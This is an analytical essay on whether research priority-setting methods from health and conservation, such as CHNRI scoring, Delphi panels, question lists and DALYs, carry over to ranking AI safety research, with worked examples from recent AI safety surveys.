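# Limits of transferring health and conservation priority-setting methods to AI safety research

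## How health and conservation set research priorities, and what AI safety has borrowed

Research priority setting means deciding which studies should come first when there is money for only some of them. Medicine and nature conservation have formalized this in priority-setting exercises, in which a group of people lists possible research, judges the items by an agreed method, and publishes the results for funders and scientists to use. AI safety researchers have recently begun to run such exercises too. It is an open question whether the methods can do the same job in AI safety. The field has no common unit of harm and no settled paradigm, and its subject changes from month to month. Many of the threats it studies have not yet occurred, and it has few experts, some of whom have ties to the companies that build the technology.

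AI safety research aims to make AI systems reliable and hard to misuse, and to keep people in control of them as they grow more capable. The work includes tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, tools for reading what goes on inside a neural network, training methods that make a model behave as intended, and software that monitors a model in use. Foundations, governments and developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models) pay for this research, but they cannot fund everything. In one call for proposals in 2025, the foundation Open Philanthropy offered $40 million across 21 kinds of technical safety research. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) say the field's main bottlenecks include a lack of money, a shortage of skilled people, and uncertainty about which research directions reduce the most risk per unit of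 effort. They argue that without a ranking, funders drift towards the most visible laboratories and fashionable approaches. Health funders had the same worry twenty years earlier, and the methods they settled on are the natural place to look for ways to rank AI safety research.

### The CHNRI method, step by step

The dominant method in health is named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI), which began at the Global Forum for Health Research in Geneva. Igor Rudan, a global health researcher at the University of Edinburgh, led the method's development from 2005 with World Bank funding. By 2026 governments, funders and international bodies had used it in more than 200 published studies, according to *Improving equity in respiratory disease outcomes in Africa using data-driven tools*, the plan for a project that will also use it. *Setting health research priorities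 using the CHNRI method* (Rudan, 2016) describes the guiding aim as showing how far each of many competing ideas could reduce disease burden (the total death and disability that a health problem causes in a population) and inequity, at a feasible cost. *Setting priorities in global child health research investments* (Rudan, Gibson and colleagues, 2008) splits the process into fifteen steps. Its core can be summarized in five: state the context, collect ideas, merge them, score them and average the scores.

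Stating the context means specifying, before anyone proposes an idea, whose health is at stake, which diseases count, what part of the world the exercise covers, how soon results should arrive, and how much risk the funder will accept. Scorers need to know whether the funder wants to put most of its money on one expensive gamble, such as a vaccine, or spread it over many safer projects.

These settings do much to determine the outcome. In 2009 the World Health Organization ran five exercises on the main causes of child death, and in all five the experts favoured research on how to deliver existing treatments over the search for new ones. Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues (2017) reviewed the first 50 exercises in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* and attributed much of this pattern to urgency and to the time frame, which was ten years in 37 of the 50. They think the priorities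 would very likely have moved towards developing new interventions and basic science if the disease had been milder and the horizon twenty or thirty years. A CHNRI ranking therefore loses most of its meaning when it is separated from its stated purpose.

The organisers then ask many researchers, often several dozen, to send in their best ideas. Researchers might all propose the sort of study they already do, so the method provides a grid of research types and sizes. Research can describe a health problem and its causes, improve the delivery of existing interventions, develop those interventions further, or discover new ones. The grid also separates ideas into broad fields of work, programmes of about five years, and questions that one paper could answer, because scorers cannot sensibly compare "understand pneumonia" with a single drug trial.

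The organisers then merge the submitted ideas. In the first 50 exercises, more than 3,000 experts submitted about 10,000 ideas, slightly over half of which duplicated others. After the organisers removed overlaps and joined related proposals, 4,282 ideas went forward to scoring, an average of 86 per exercise. The organisers have real power at this stage because they choose the wording that everyone else will judge.

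Each scorer then works through the list alone, with no discussion or required reading, and judges every idea against a set of criteria. The standard set has five criteria, each stated as a question. The last column of the table below shows invented scores for one idea.

| Criterion | What the scorer decides | Example score |
|---|---|---|
| Answerability | Could researchers answer the question, and do so ethically? | 72 |
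| Effectiveness | Could the new knowledge lead to an intervention that works? | 70 |
| Deliverability | Could health services deliver the intervention, and would people accept it? | 68 |
| Disease burden | Could the intervention improve health substantially? | 40 |
| Equity | Could it reach the most vulnerable groups? | 60 |

A "yes" counts as 1 and a "no" as 0. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens, 2016), another paper in the same series, explains the two remaining options, which people easily confuse. A scorer who knows the subject but is undecided enters 0.5, while one who does not know enough to judge leaves the cell blank. Some organisers discourage the 0.5. *Research priorities to reduce the impact of COVID-19* did so on the ground that it pulls every idea's score towards the middle and makes the ideas on the final list harder to tell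 apart.

To score an idea on one criterion, the organisers add up the answers, divide by the number of people who answered, and multiply by 100. *Setting national research priorities for difficult-to-treat depression in the UK between 2021-2026* sets out this formula. Suppose ten people judge whether a question is answerable. Six say yes (1 point each), one is informed but undecided (0.5), two say no (0), and one leaves the cell blank because they don't know. The answers add up to 6.5 and nine people answered, so the score is 6.5/9, or 72%. If the organisers had counted the blank as a "no", they would have divided by ten and got 65%.

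The overall score is the unweighted average of the five criterion scores. For the idea in the table, that is (72 + 70 + 68 + 40 + 60)/5 = 62. Funders, patients or members of the public may give some criteria more weight than others. If they counted disease burden twice, the same idea's score would fall to 350/6, or 58. Only 13 of the first 50 exercises involved these groups at this stage. Changing the criteria was more common. Two-thirds of those exercises departed from the standard five. Some used only three and one used thirteen. The most frequent additions were low cost, feasibility, acceptability and sustainability.

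A score of 72 reflects the share of informed scorers who said yes. Rudan calls this "collective optimism", which is about right. The score doesn't measure how large the benefit would be. An idea scores 100 whether all ten scorers think it would just clear the bar or all ten think it would transform child health. Because the score averages five criteria, an idea that every scorer calls unanswerable could in principle still get 80 with full marks on the other four, though few real ideas are likely to have that profile.

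Scoring ideas on separate criteria shows funders differences that a single overall rating would hide. In the newborn-health exercise that Yoshida and colleagues analysed, the 205 ideas had a median score of 76 for answerability and 42 for reducing disease burden. The experts were fairly sure that researchers could do most of the studies, but much less sure that the studies would do much to reduce disease.

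Rudan compares the scores with the information that investors have about companies on a stock market, and calls it a common misconception that they determine where funders should put their money. In *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, Rudan (2025) recalls a meeting in Geneva after the five child-mortality exercises, where representatives of funding organisations looked at the ten leading priorities for each cause of death. They ranked them by their chance of getting funded and divided an imaginary $100 among them. Sixteen people handed in completed sheets. The average sums ran from $2.50 to $20.10, an eightfold difference even among top priorities, and the funders' views of what was attractive often differed from those of the researchers. Rudan concludes that funders should take part early. A sceptic might conclude instead that a careful ranking is one input among several and perhaps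 not the strongest.

### Delphi studies and the James Lind Alliance

Delphi studies, unlike CHNRI, show experts how the others answered so that they can reconsider their own answers. Rudan and Sheikh (2025), in *Ideometrics*, a survey of more than 70 methods for producing and judging ideas, trace the technique to Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in 1963. Experts answer a questionnaire and give their reasons. The organisers remove the names and send everyone a summary of the responses and the arguments, and the experts answer again. Someone who rated a risk as grave may learn that most colleagues rated it as mild because of a fact that the person did not know, and may lower the rating or write a reply that changes the others' minds. After two or three rounds, the organisers report where the experts have converged and where they have not.

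CHNRI averages experts' independent scores, so their errors tend to cancel out. In a Delphi study, experts read each other's answers, so their errors are no longer independent. But if one expert out of fifty knows something decisive, CHNRI gives that knowledge a weight of one fiftieth, while a Delphi study gives it a chance to spread. Rudan objects that a Delphi process is not transparent, replicable or democratic, because the managers or a forceful participant can sway the rest at every stage. This objection applies to panels that meet and talk. It is weaker against anonymous studies, although the organisers still decide how to summarise the reasons they pass on.

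Both methods leave the judgement to experts. The James Lind Alliance, a British initiative started in 2004, holds that patients, their carers and the clinicians who treat them should decide what research is for. It brings these groups together in "priority setting partnerships". *Ethics and health research priority setting*, a review of such frameworks, describes the procedure. The organisers first gather "uncertainties", which are questions about a condition that people want answered and research has not settled, from surveys and from existing guidelines and reviews. They remove overlaps and check the literature to exclude questions that have already been answered, which usually leaves 60 to 70. A second survey, which gives the responses of patients and carers the same weight as those of clinicians, cuts the list to between 20 and 30. Finally, 12 to 30 people attend a workshop, where they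 discuss the remaining questions in small groups and agree on a top ten.

The Alliance's method has no set criteria and almost no calculation at the end. Participants judge for themselves what matters and decide the order by discussion in a workshop. The Alliance controls bias by excluding the pharmaceutical industry, other commercial firms, and researchers who are not also clinicians, patients or carers, rather than by using a scoring scheme. The procedure transfers well between diseases. *What Matters Most*, an Australian exercise on cancer in children and adolescents, followed the same sequence of two surveys, a literature check and a workshop.

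### Conservation: a hundred questions, and a look at the horizon

Conservation researchers have instead favoured lists of about a hundred questions whose answers would help people who manage land, water and wildlife. A large group of scientists and practitioners submits candidate questions, sorts them into themes, and revises and cuts them until a fixed number remains. One example comes from conservation physiology, which studies how the bodies of wild organisms cope with a changing environment. In the last stage of *One hundred research questions in conservation physiology*, the organisers posted a near-final list in an open document, and for two weeks every author could approve, reject or revise each question. The organisers then closed the document and made the final changes.

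The questions on that list are not ranked, and the organisers listed the themes alphabetically so that readers would not mistake the order for a ranking. They could have added a round of expert scoring but chose not to, because priorities differ between regions, ecosystems and species. A question about heat stress in corals, for example, may be urgent in one country and unimportant in another. This is a reasonable concern, which a CHNRI organiser would address by narrowing the context until a single ranking made sense. Without a ranking, a funder learns which hundred questions a community takes seriously but has to decide alone which ten to fund.

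A horizon scan searches for emerging issues that few people have noticed yet. Panel members each propose several issues, score one another's proposals for novelty and potential importance, discuss the leading candidates, and score them again before publishing a short list. The scoring rounds resemble a Delphi study. Because novelty counts, the list leaves out the best-known threats by design, including habitat loss, the obvious danger to most species. The list is therefore not a ranking of what matters most. Conservationists keep horizon scans separate from exercises that identify priority questions, and *Priority Questions and Horizon Scanning for Conservation* (Kark, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) treats the two as distinct kinds of exercise that can be compared.

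### Three exercises in AI safety

Of the AI exercises, the survey by O'Brien and colleagues is the most similar to CHNRI. The similarity seems to come from facing similar problems rather than from borrowing, since the team says it modelled its method on a 2023 survey of governance practices by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Between December 2024 and March 2025, the team asked specialists from universities, companies and non-profit organisations to rate technical research on two criteria, using a list of 105 research areas in 20 categories. Respondents picked the categories they knew, saw a short description of each area, and rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), or answered "I don't know". The team invited 515 researchers, and 53 rated at least one area.

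Importance is how much solving a research problem would reduce harm. Respondents rated how much they agreed that resolving an area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. Tractability is how much progress a given amount of money and time would produce. For this, respondents rated how much they agreed that about $10 million in additional funding, spent over two years, would bring significant and measurable advances. The team multiplies the two mean scores to get an area's "promise", which has a maximum of 25.

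Research on forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow ranked first, with mean ratings of 5.00 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, giving it a promise score of 21.25. Next came tests for whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (20.22), tests for deception, scheming and persuasion (20.19), monitoring of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own (19.70), and tests of hacking ability (19.13). Practical work on measuring and monitoring AI systems consistently scored well, while theory about how neural networks learn ranked near the bottom. O'Brien and colleagues also identify areas, mostly in security, that respondents thought vital but out of reach with $10 million. Access control, for example, scored 4.75 on importance but 2.75 on tractability.

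The CHNRI reviews show a similar pattern in health. When scorers did not know how large a problem was or what caused it, research to describe and measure it usually ranked highest. AI specialists may have put forecasting and testing first for much the same reason. The time frame probably contributed too. The budget of ten million dollars over two years serves the same purpose as the stated context in a CHNRI exercise, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that it counts against slow or expensive work.

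O'Brien and colleagues multiply importance by tractability, whereas CHNRI averages its scores, and this difference affects the results. Three areas have the same average score of 4.25: measuring cyber threats from advanced models (4.25 for importance and 4.25 for tractability), handling conflicts between different values (4.50 and 4.00), and studying how language models reason (5.00 and 3.50). Their products are 18.06, 18.00 and 17.50, so among areas with the same average, those with more uneven scores rank lower. O'Brien and colleagues want this, because they think an area should do well on both counts before it deserves priority. Multiplication also reduces a problem with CHNRI, in which an unanswerable research idea can still get a high total, but does not remove it entirely. Because the scale starts at 1, an area with the highest importance and lowest tractability ratings still gets 5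 points out of 25, whereas it would get none if the lowest rating were zero.

O'Brien and colleagues did not adopt every part of the health method. In health, the people who score the ideas are usually the people who proposed them. O'Brien and colleagues instead drew up their list from the literature, chiefly a 2024 overview of open problems in language-model safety, and refined it with about 15 experts. When they asked respondents what was missing, the answers contained 16 further research directions. They also let respondents choose which categories to rate, whereas CHNRI organisers send everyone the whole list. A specialist in hardware security and a specialist in AI evaluation may therefore never have rated the same item, and if one group scores more generously, its areas will rank higher without being more promising. The published ranking also has smaller flaws. It leaves out 29 areas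 that received too few ratings, and two of the fifteen areas listed as most promising score below 4 on tractability, although the team says an area needs at least 4 on both criteria to be listed.

The AI survey also leaves out deliverability, which is a more serious loss. CHNRI scorers have to judge whether anyone could put the eventual intervention into practice. Respondents to the AI survey instead rated importance by what would happen if the solutions were implemented, so they did not have to judge whether developers would adopt a safety technique that slows their models down or costs them money. The survey leaves out equity too. That choice is defensible for a survey about severe harm, but equity was a large part of the purpose of setting priorities in child health.

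Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, instead used the Delphi method to assess risks. They recruited 272 experts in 37 countries, and 214 completed the three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. The 24 risks came from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology catalogue in which 1,725 entries from 74 earlier frameworks had been sorted. Experts rated the risks they said they knew about. Between rounds they received charts of the panel's answers, the anonymous written reasons and a summary of those reasons, and could then revise their ratings.

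For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely each level seemed over the next five years. This lets them express doubt, which a single rating does not. An expert who puts 10 points on negligible, 20 on minor, 30 on substantial, 25 on severe and 15 on catastrophic gives the risk an expected severity of 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 0.75 = 3.15 and a 15% chance of catastrophe. The experts did this twice, once assuming that governments and organisations carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts against the risks.

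On present trends, dangerous capabilities in AI systems, competitive races between developers or states, and weapons and cyberattacks each scored 3.49, followed by the concentration of power at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. These gaps are so small that the order within the top five means almost nothing. More strikingly, the panel's average probability of catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or a loss of over $100 billion, was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Assuming pragmatic efforts, only five risks remained at or above 10%, but none of the 24 was below 5%.

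Saeri and colleagues kept the Delphi tradition's rounds, anonymity and exchange of reasons, but did not insist on convergence. When they asked who is most vulnerable to each risk and who should deal with it, they counted the panel as agreed only if at least 90% of answers lay within one point of the median and more than 60% fell exactly on it. They set no such test for severity and instead published the spread of opinion, which was widest over the chance of catastrophe. That seems right, because rewarding agreement on such a question would mainly have produced agreement out of fatigue.

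The study does not rank research. Saeri and colleagues say they did not ask how tractable each risk is or which countermeasures would work, and they warn against inferring tractability from the gap between their two scenarios. For example, the chance of catastrophe from competitive races fell from about 17% to 7%, a larger drop than for most risks, but this does not show that funding would achieve the most there. Experts may think such risks are easier to reduce, or may believe that efforts are already under way, or the numbers may have fallen further simply because they started higher. The study's design cannot separate these explanations. Even a sound estimate of tractability would concern policy in general, while a research funder needs to know what one more project would add. In CHNRI, the same scorers judge the size of the problem and the prospects of the research for each idea. In AI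 safety, different people have rated the severity of 24 risks and the promise of 76 of the 105 research areas, and there is no agreed way to match one list to the other.

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) came out of a conference held in Singapore in April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A committee of eight, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song, drafted a synthesis of earlier reports and research agendas. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the organisers revised the text over several rounds until it covered points of broad agreement. The document groups technical safety research problems under three headings: assessing the risks of AI systems, developing systems that people can trust, and controlling them after release. The problems range from better audits and benchmarks to methods for proving that a system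 meets its specification and tools for monitoring it in use. The document was updated at a second conference in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, and now has a separate heading for society's ability to withstand AI failures.

No one scored topics for either version. The procedure most resembles conservation's hundred questions, in which many people also corrected a shared draft and the final list was unranked. But the conservation scientists had to leave things out to stay within a limit of one hundred, while the Singapore drafters had no limit. Their closest thing to a selection rule is an interest in topics on which rival companies and countries could cooperate without harming their own interests, as competing aircraft makers do when they share safety information. They mark some examples in the text. The 2026 version also flags problems that recent events have made urgent,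 again without stating a test for what qualifies.

Revising a text towards broad agreement also hides disagreement that scored methods reveal. CHNRI organisers and Delphi panels publish how far their experts disagreed, so a reader can see when an item in the middle of the list has both strong supporters and strong opponents. A consensus process either softens such an idea until everyone can accept it or drops it. That may not matter much when the aim is to describe a young field to governments and newcomers. But a foundation with $10 million to spend would probably find every project it was already considering in the Singapore document, and no help in choosing between them.

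## What has to hold for a method to carry over

A scored ranking would give that foundation a more definite answer than a consensus document, but the answer is only useful if the method still works outside the field it came from. The differences between AI safety and the older fields, such as the lack of a common unit of harm, are not by themselves reasons to reject a method. Medicine and conservation also differ in many ways that don't affect how either should rank research.

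### The form of the objection

A difference becomes an objection when someone can fill in this argument:

1. The method delivers a certain output only if condition A holds.
2. Condition A does not hold in AI safety research.
3. No change that organisers could realistically make would restore A or make it unnecessary.
4. So the method does not deliver that output in AI safety research.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Disease burden, one of CHNRI's criteria, does not apply to bad teaching, but this is not a good reason to reject CHNRI for research on schools. Organisers can easily replace that criterion by asking whether a research idea would improve children's learning, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. Other objections fail because they rely on a condition that the method never needed. In Rudan and colleagues' review of the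 first 50 CHNRI exercises, 11 did not score the effect on disease burden at all.

A difference between fields defeats a method if the output no longer serves its purpose, and only weakens it if the output is still useful but less precise or reliable. The newborn-health exercise is an example of weakening. Yoshida and colleagues compared the top 20 ideas of the 53 scorers based in high-income countries with the top 20 of the 38 based in poorer ones. Only eight ideas appeared on both lists, though chance alone would have produced about two. A funder who wanted the exact top 20 would get a different answer depending on who had scored, but one who wanted a few safe choices could start with the eight, including the idea that both groups put first.

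Critics also have to show that the difficulty sets AI safety apart, since health or conservation may have it too. In health, for example, CHNRI organisers typically hear from 30% to 70% of the experts they invite, and Yoshida and colleagues concede that they don't know how the missing answers affect the results. The problem is worse in AI safety, where only about 10% of the researchers whom O'Brien and colleagues invited rated anything. A method that works despite a difficulty in health may fail when the difficulty is much worse.

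Replying that health has the same problem is also a weaker defence of a method than it sounds. It shows only that people still run priority-setting exercises in health. Defenders of the method would have to show that those exercises achieve their purpose despite the problem. Otherwise, the objection applies to both fields.

### Forecast, record or fair decision

It is often unclear whether a priority-setting exercise is meant to forecast which research will prove valuable, record what experts think, or produce a decision that people accept as fair. Rudan's 2016 account of CHNRI contains all three aims. The comparison with stock-market information treats the scores as a record of expert opinion. But Rudan also justifies the method by the surprising accuracy of crowds and expects it to protect funders from risky investments, which makes sense only if the scores have some value as a forecast.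 Rudan also hopes that clear, open steps will lead users to see the process as legitimate.

A forecast needs scorers who know something about how research turns out and whose mistakes differ enough to cancel out. The scorers need not be typical of their field, and nobody has to like the procedure. If one person could reliably predict which research would succeed, a funder who wanted only a forecast should ask that person alone.

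A survey can accurately record what experts believe even if they are wrong, as long as enough of them answer, understand the questions in the same way, and say what they believe. A survey of geologists in the 1920s would have found that most rejected continental drift. It would have been a bad forecast of later findings, despite recording the geologists' opinions accurately. A funder can still use such a record to see where experts disagree and which projects will struggle to find willing researchers.

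For a decision to be fair, the people who have to live with it need to know the criteria, have some say, and be confident that nobody with a stake in the result controlled it. The James Lind Alliance excludes drug companies for this reason. Fairness is separate from accuracy, because a company scientist's scores might be the most accurate on the panel and outsiders would still have reason to distrust a list that the company's scientists had dominated.

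These aims can conflict. Rudan argues that including non-experts in the scoring makes the collective judgement less accurate, and so prefers to let patients and the public weight the criteria while experts score the ideas. An organiser who cares most about fairness might accept the loss of accuracy. It also follows that a difference between fields can make one output useless without affecting another. For example, if nobody in a field knows which research will prove useful, a forecast is worthless, but an accurate record of the experts' uncertainty would still be valuable.

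### When collective opinion is useful

Rudan gives four conditions for collective opinion to be useful, which also appear in James Surowiecki's book *The Wisdom of Crowds*:

- Diversity: each participant has some private information.
- Independence: participants do not influence one another's answers.
- Decentralisation: participants differ and can draw on local knowledge.
- Aggregation: someone has a way to turn the many answers into one.

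Rudan thinks CHNRI meets all four conditions because organisers collect scores by e-mail from experts around the world, who never discuss them. E-mail handles aggregation and stops scorers from copying each other, but it cannot make their errors independent. People who trained in the same few laboratories and read the same papers can all be wrong in the same direction.

Averaging the scores of more people reduces error less when their errors are correlated. Suppose every scorer's error has the same variance, and the errors of any two scorers have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the average error of *n* scorers, as a fraction of one scorer's variance, is then *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*. If *r* is zero, fifty scorers reduce the variance to 1/50, or 0.02. If *r* is 0.3, they reduce it only to 0.3 + 0.7/50 = 0.314, which is slightly better than three independent scorers would manage. Adding a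 thousand more would barely help, because the variance can never fall below 0.3. Organisers cannot easily find out what *r* is on their own panel, because measuring the scorers' errors requires knowing the right answers.

The four conditions mainly concern forecasts. A Delphi study is designed so that experts' answers are independent only in the first round, which arguably makes it a better record of considered opinion. Evidence that AI safety experts influence each other would therefore count against using their answers as a forecast more than against using them as a record of opinion.

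In his list, Rudan also assumes that the scorers know enough about the subject. In a 2016 companion paper, he and his colleagues tested what happens when scorers don't. Groups of 122 to 175 second-year medical students answered ten numerical questions on their first-year course, ten on general knowledge and ten on astronomy, with thirty seconds for each question. In their own subject, the median answers for the number of bones in the adult body (206) and pairs of cranial nerves (12) were exactly right. In astronomy, the median answer for the distance to the star Sirius was 6,900 light years, but the true figure is about nine. The median answers to medical questions were also wrong when most students lacked the relevant knowledge. For the number of bases in the human genome, the median was about 23.5 million, but the correct figure is 3 billion.

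The median still beat about 93% of the individual students in astronomy, compared with 79% in medicine. The group did best relative to its members in the subject it knew least about, because so many individual guesses were even further off. So a group can outperform nearly all its members and still be useless as a guide. This weakens the usual argument for CHNRI, which is that groups outperform individuals.

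The same paper includes a test closer to CHNRI's way of scoring. The researchers asked 122 students which of two celebrities was older, for 20 pairs. The majority was right for 18 pairs. When students could also answer "not sure" or leave a blank, the collective score was right for 19. Rudan and colleagues accept that the improvement may be due to chance. Most students had probably heard of most of the celebrities, and it is less obvious that experts know as much about research that nobody has done yet.

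### The missing gold standard

All of these questions had known answers, unlike CHNRI's, as its developers acknowledge. Rudan and colleagues distinguish between factual questions, forecasts that can soon be checked (such as a football result), and opinions that can't easily be checked. They place CHNRI closest to the third. Yoshida and colleagues also say that opinions about future outcomes have no "gold standard".

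They nevertheless consider it largely settled that a group's opinion is more reliable than an individual's. They argue that opinion rests partly on knowledge, so what holds for collective knowledge should hold for collective opinion, and that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, have a good record. Both arguments are weak. The astronomy results show that collective knowledge can be terrible. Prediction markets cover events whose outcomes eventually become known, so traders who are wrong lose money and can learn from it, but a scorer who misjudges a research idea may never find out.

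Yoshida and colleagues could test only stability, meaning whether a different draw of scorers would produce a similar list. This is a reasonable test of a record of scorers' views but a weak test of a forecast, because a stable list can still be wrong.

Rudan and colleagues point out that funders seldom pay for low-ranked ideas, so nobody learns what those ideas would have produced. Waiting for the results of funded projects therefore won't show whether the ranking was right. A proper test would need a funder to choose some low-ranked projects by lottery, pay for them alongside the high-ranked ones, and compare the results years later.

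The closest thing to an evaluation is much less demanding. In *Global newborn health research priorities identified in 2014*, Gupta, Rao and colleagues (2022) searched the literature, trial registries and funders' websites for work on twenty World Health Organization priorities. Rudan reports that they rated uptake as high for eight priorities, moderate for eleven and low for one. This is encouraging if the aim is to influence research, but the search covered only those twenty priorities, so it cannot show how much of the work would have happened without the list. Uptake also does not show that the research improved anyone's health.

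Yoshida (2019), a doctoral thesis on the CHNRI method, notes that its quality and impact have received little evaluation. *Approaches, tools and methods used for setting priorities in health research* (Yoshida, 2016) found 165 exercises from 2001 to 2014, of which 26% used CHNRI and 24% used Delphi. Those figures show that organisers find CHNRI practical, but not whether the ideas ranked highest were the best ones.

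CHNRI works in health in the sense that it produces a fairly stable record of expert opinion and many institutions accept its results. Nobody has shown that it predicts which research will prove valuable. The objection that a ranking cannot predict the most valuable AI safety research may be right, but it does not yet identify a difference from health. Nor do the health rankings prove that an AI safety ranking would identify the most valuable research. It is more useful for a funder to compare a ranking with the likely alternative, which is often the judgement of a few advisers and has no gold standard either.

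### Earlier transfers between fields

Methods for weighing evidence and ranking research have moved between fields before. Conservation borrowed from evidence-based medicine, in which doctors choose treatments using systematic reviews of studies, ideally randomised trials, instead of habit or authority. In 2004 the conservation scientist William Sutherland and three colleagues called for conservation to do the same. The analogy has limits, because trials are harder to run on wetlands than on patients, no two wetlands are alike, and a measure that helps birds may cost farmers their income.

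Conservationists went on to publish reviews of what works, for example in controlling invasive freshwater species, so the central technique carried over. Getting people to use the results was harder. In 2017 Sutherland and a co-author complained of "evidence complacency" in conservation. Evans and colleagues replied the same year, calling for embracing the complexity of conservation decisions and building closer relationships between researchers and decision-makers. If they are right, better reviews alone would not have been enough, because the missing condition was social.

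CHNRI's first use outside health was in education. Read, Fernandez-Hermosilla and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying Research Priorities for School Improvement in the Developing World*, ran the exercise for a development organisation that had already taken part in one on health. They concluded that the model "cannot be entirely transferred". They asked 84 experts for ideas, received 22 replies, and combined these with the sponsor's documents into 267 research options. They doubted that education experts would score so many, so they merged the options into 89. They also replaced CHNRI's five criteria with four: the effect on school systems, on schools and on pupils, and the feasibility of the research.

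Of the 115 people invited to score, 37 replied. The top question, on how to teach large primary classes well, got 93.17 out of 100, but the order below it was fragile. The questions ranked second to fourth were within 0.21 points of each other, and any one of the 17 people who scored the second-ranked question could have lowered its score by about 1.5 points by changing one answer from yes to no. Read and colleagues acknowledge that the differences are small and recommend using the ranking as a starting point for discussion. The sponsor based a call for research proposals on their report. Judged by that use, the method carried over in a weakened form, though the paper does not report whether the chosen research helped any pupils.

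Similar changes were common within health. By 2008 one group had replaced CHNRI's effectiveness criterion with feasibility and added another for filling a critical gap in knowledge, and most of the first 50 exercises changed the criteria in some way. Since Rudan encourages users to adapt the criteria, it is fairer to define the method as listing ideas, having experts score them separately against stated criteria and averaging the results. Defined that way, it has carried over almost everywhere, although the original five criteria often failed to carry over even from one health problem to the next. But this flexibility makes it hard to show that the method doesn't suit a new field, because organisers can fix nearly any mismatch by rewriting a criterion, and they will get a ranking whether or not the scorers can judge ideas against the new one.

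The closest precedent for AI safety is probably *80 questions for UK biological security* (Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues, 2021), which applied conservation's question-listing method to dangers that include pandemics and engineered pathogens. A panel of six, including Sutherland, recruited 41 participants from universities, government and elsewhere. The participants consulted another 168 experts and proposed 450 questions. In an anonymous vote, 32 participants picked the top tenth of the questions in each category they knew. Then 35 participants met for a day in Cambridge to rewrite the questions, sort them into gold, silver and bronze, and settle on a final 80.

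Each question was supposed to have a factual answer that did not depend on value judgements, but not every question on the final list does. One asks what principles the UK should adopt towards species created with de-extinction technologies, which nobody could answer without making a value judgement. Kemp and colleagues also admit that they took no specific steps to find neglected questions of unusually high impact. They cite Goodwin and Wright, who found that none of the forecasting methods they examined did enough to anticipate improbable but very damaging events. Kemp and colleagues suggest that future organisers appoint devil's advocates to challenge the prevailing view. This gap is serious for a field concerned with catastrophe, although the proposed remedy would take little effort.

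The workshop took place in July 2019, a few months before COVID-19 appeared, so the pandemic became an accidental test of the list. Four of the 80 questions mention influenza and none mentions a coronavirus, but others are about protecting against unknown diseases, mobilising health workers quickly, and making quarantine effective. The participants could choose questions whose answers would have been useful against COVID-19 without singling out a coronavirus, partly because these questions were broad. Kemp and colleagues list the preference for general questions among the method's limitations.

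## The lack of a shared measure of harm

An organiser who adapts the CHNRI method to AI safety must replace its disease burden criterion with one for the harm AI could do. This is harder than writing a new criterion for schools because the harms, which include financial losses from fraud and deaths from a biological weapon, have so little in common. Loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them, could mean anything from an expensive shutdown to human extinction. AI safety researchers have no equivalent of the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), the unit health researchers use to compare very different diseases.

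### What a DALY measures

One DALY is the loss of the equivalent of one year of full health, according to the World Health Organization's *Disease burden, 2000–2021*. The total for a disease has two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

Researchers calculate years of life lost by multiplying the number of deaths by the years each person could otherwise have expected to live. They calculate years lived with disability in a given year by multiplying the number of people living with the condition by a disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death.

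Our World in Data (2026) uses drowning and cataracts to show why a shared measure of harm is useful. Drowning kills people but leaves few survivors disabled, while cataracts blind people without killing them. If ten eight-year-olds drown in a district in one year, and each would otherwise have lived to 88, they lose 10 × 80 = 800 years of life. If 4,000 people in the district are blind from cataracts that same year, and the disability weight for blindness is 0.2 (an invented figure), they lose 4,000 × 0.2 = 800 years of healthy life. Each problem therefore causes a loss of 800 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs).

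The comparison between cataracts and drownings depends on several value judgements. If the weight for blindness were 0.4, the cataracts would count for twice as much as the drownings. Researchers derive the weights largely from surveys that ask people which of two patients is healthier, so the weights summarise opinions about health. Under the DALY, a death at age 8 also counts for eight times as much as a death at age 78, if both people would have lived to 88. The DALY treats one person losing thirty years as equal to thirty people losing one year each, and it ignores grief and lost income.

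Earlier versions of the DALY also discounted future losses by 3% a year. At that rate, 80 lost years count as about 30, and the ten drownings fall from 800 DALYs to about 300. The cataracts stay at 800, because people bear that loss in the current year. Health researchers later dropped the discount, which changed the relative size of many problems even though no one's health had changed.

The DALY is therefore a set of exchange rates that enough people have agreed to use. AI safety researchers would need a similar agreement, and more facts about AI would not produce one on their own. They could use the DALY to measure the harm from a pathogen designed with AI, but not from a rigged election. If 8 billion people each lost 50 years of life in a human extinction, the total would be about 400 billion DALYs, with nothing added for the people who would have been born later. Some philosophers think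 those people account for most of the loss, and others think that failing to be born harms nobody.

### The argument, and two prices for a life

Put in the form that any such objection has to take, the argument is:

1. A single ranking of research on fraud, biological weapons and loss of control shows where money would prevent the most harm only if scorers measure all three harms in the same unit.
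2. AI safety researchers have no such unit.
3. Organisers cannot realistically supply one or manage without it.
4. So a single ranking cannot show where money would prevent the most harm.

The two large AI surveys provide good evidence for the second premise. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold for severe harm at 100 lives or $10 billion, which works out at $100 million a life. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold for catastrophe at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 a life. The first value per life is a thousand times the second.

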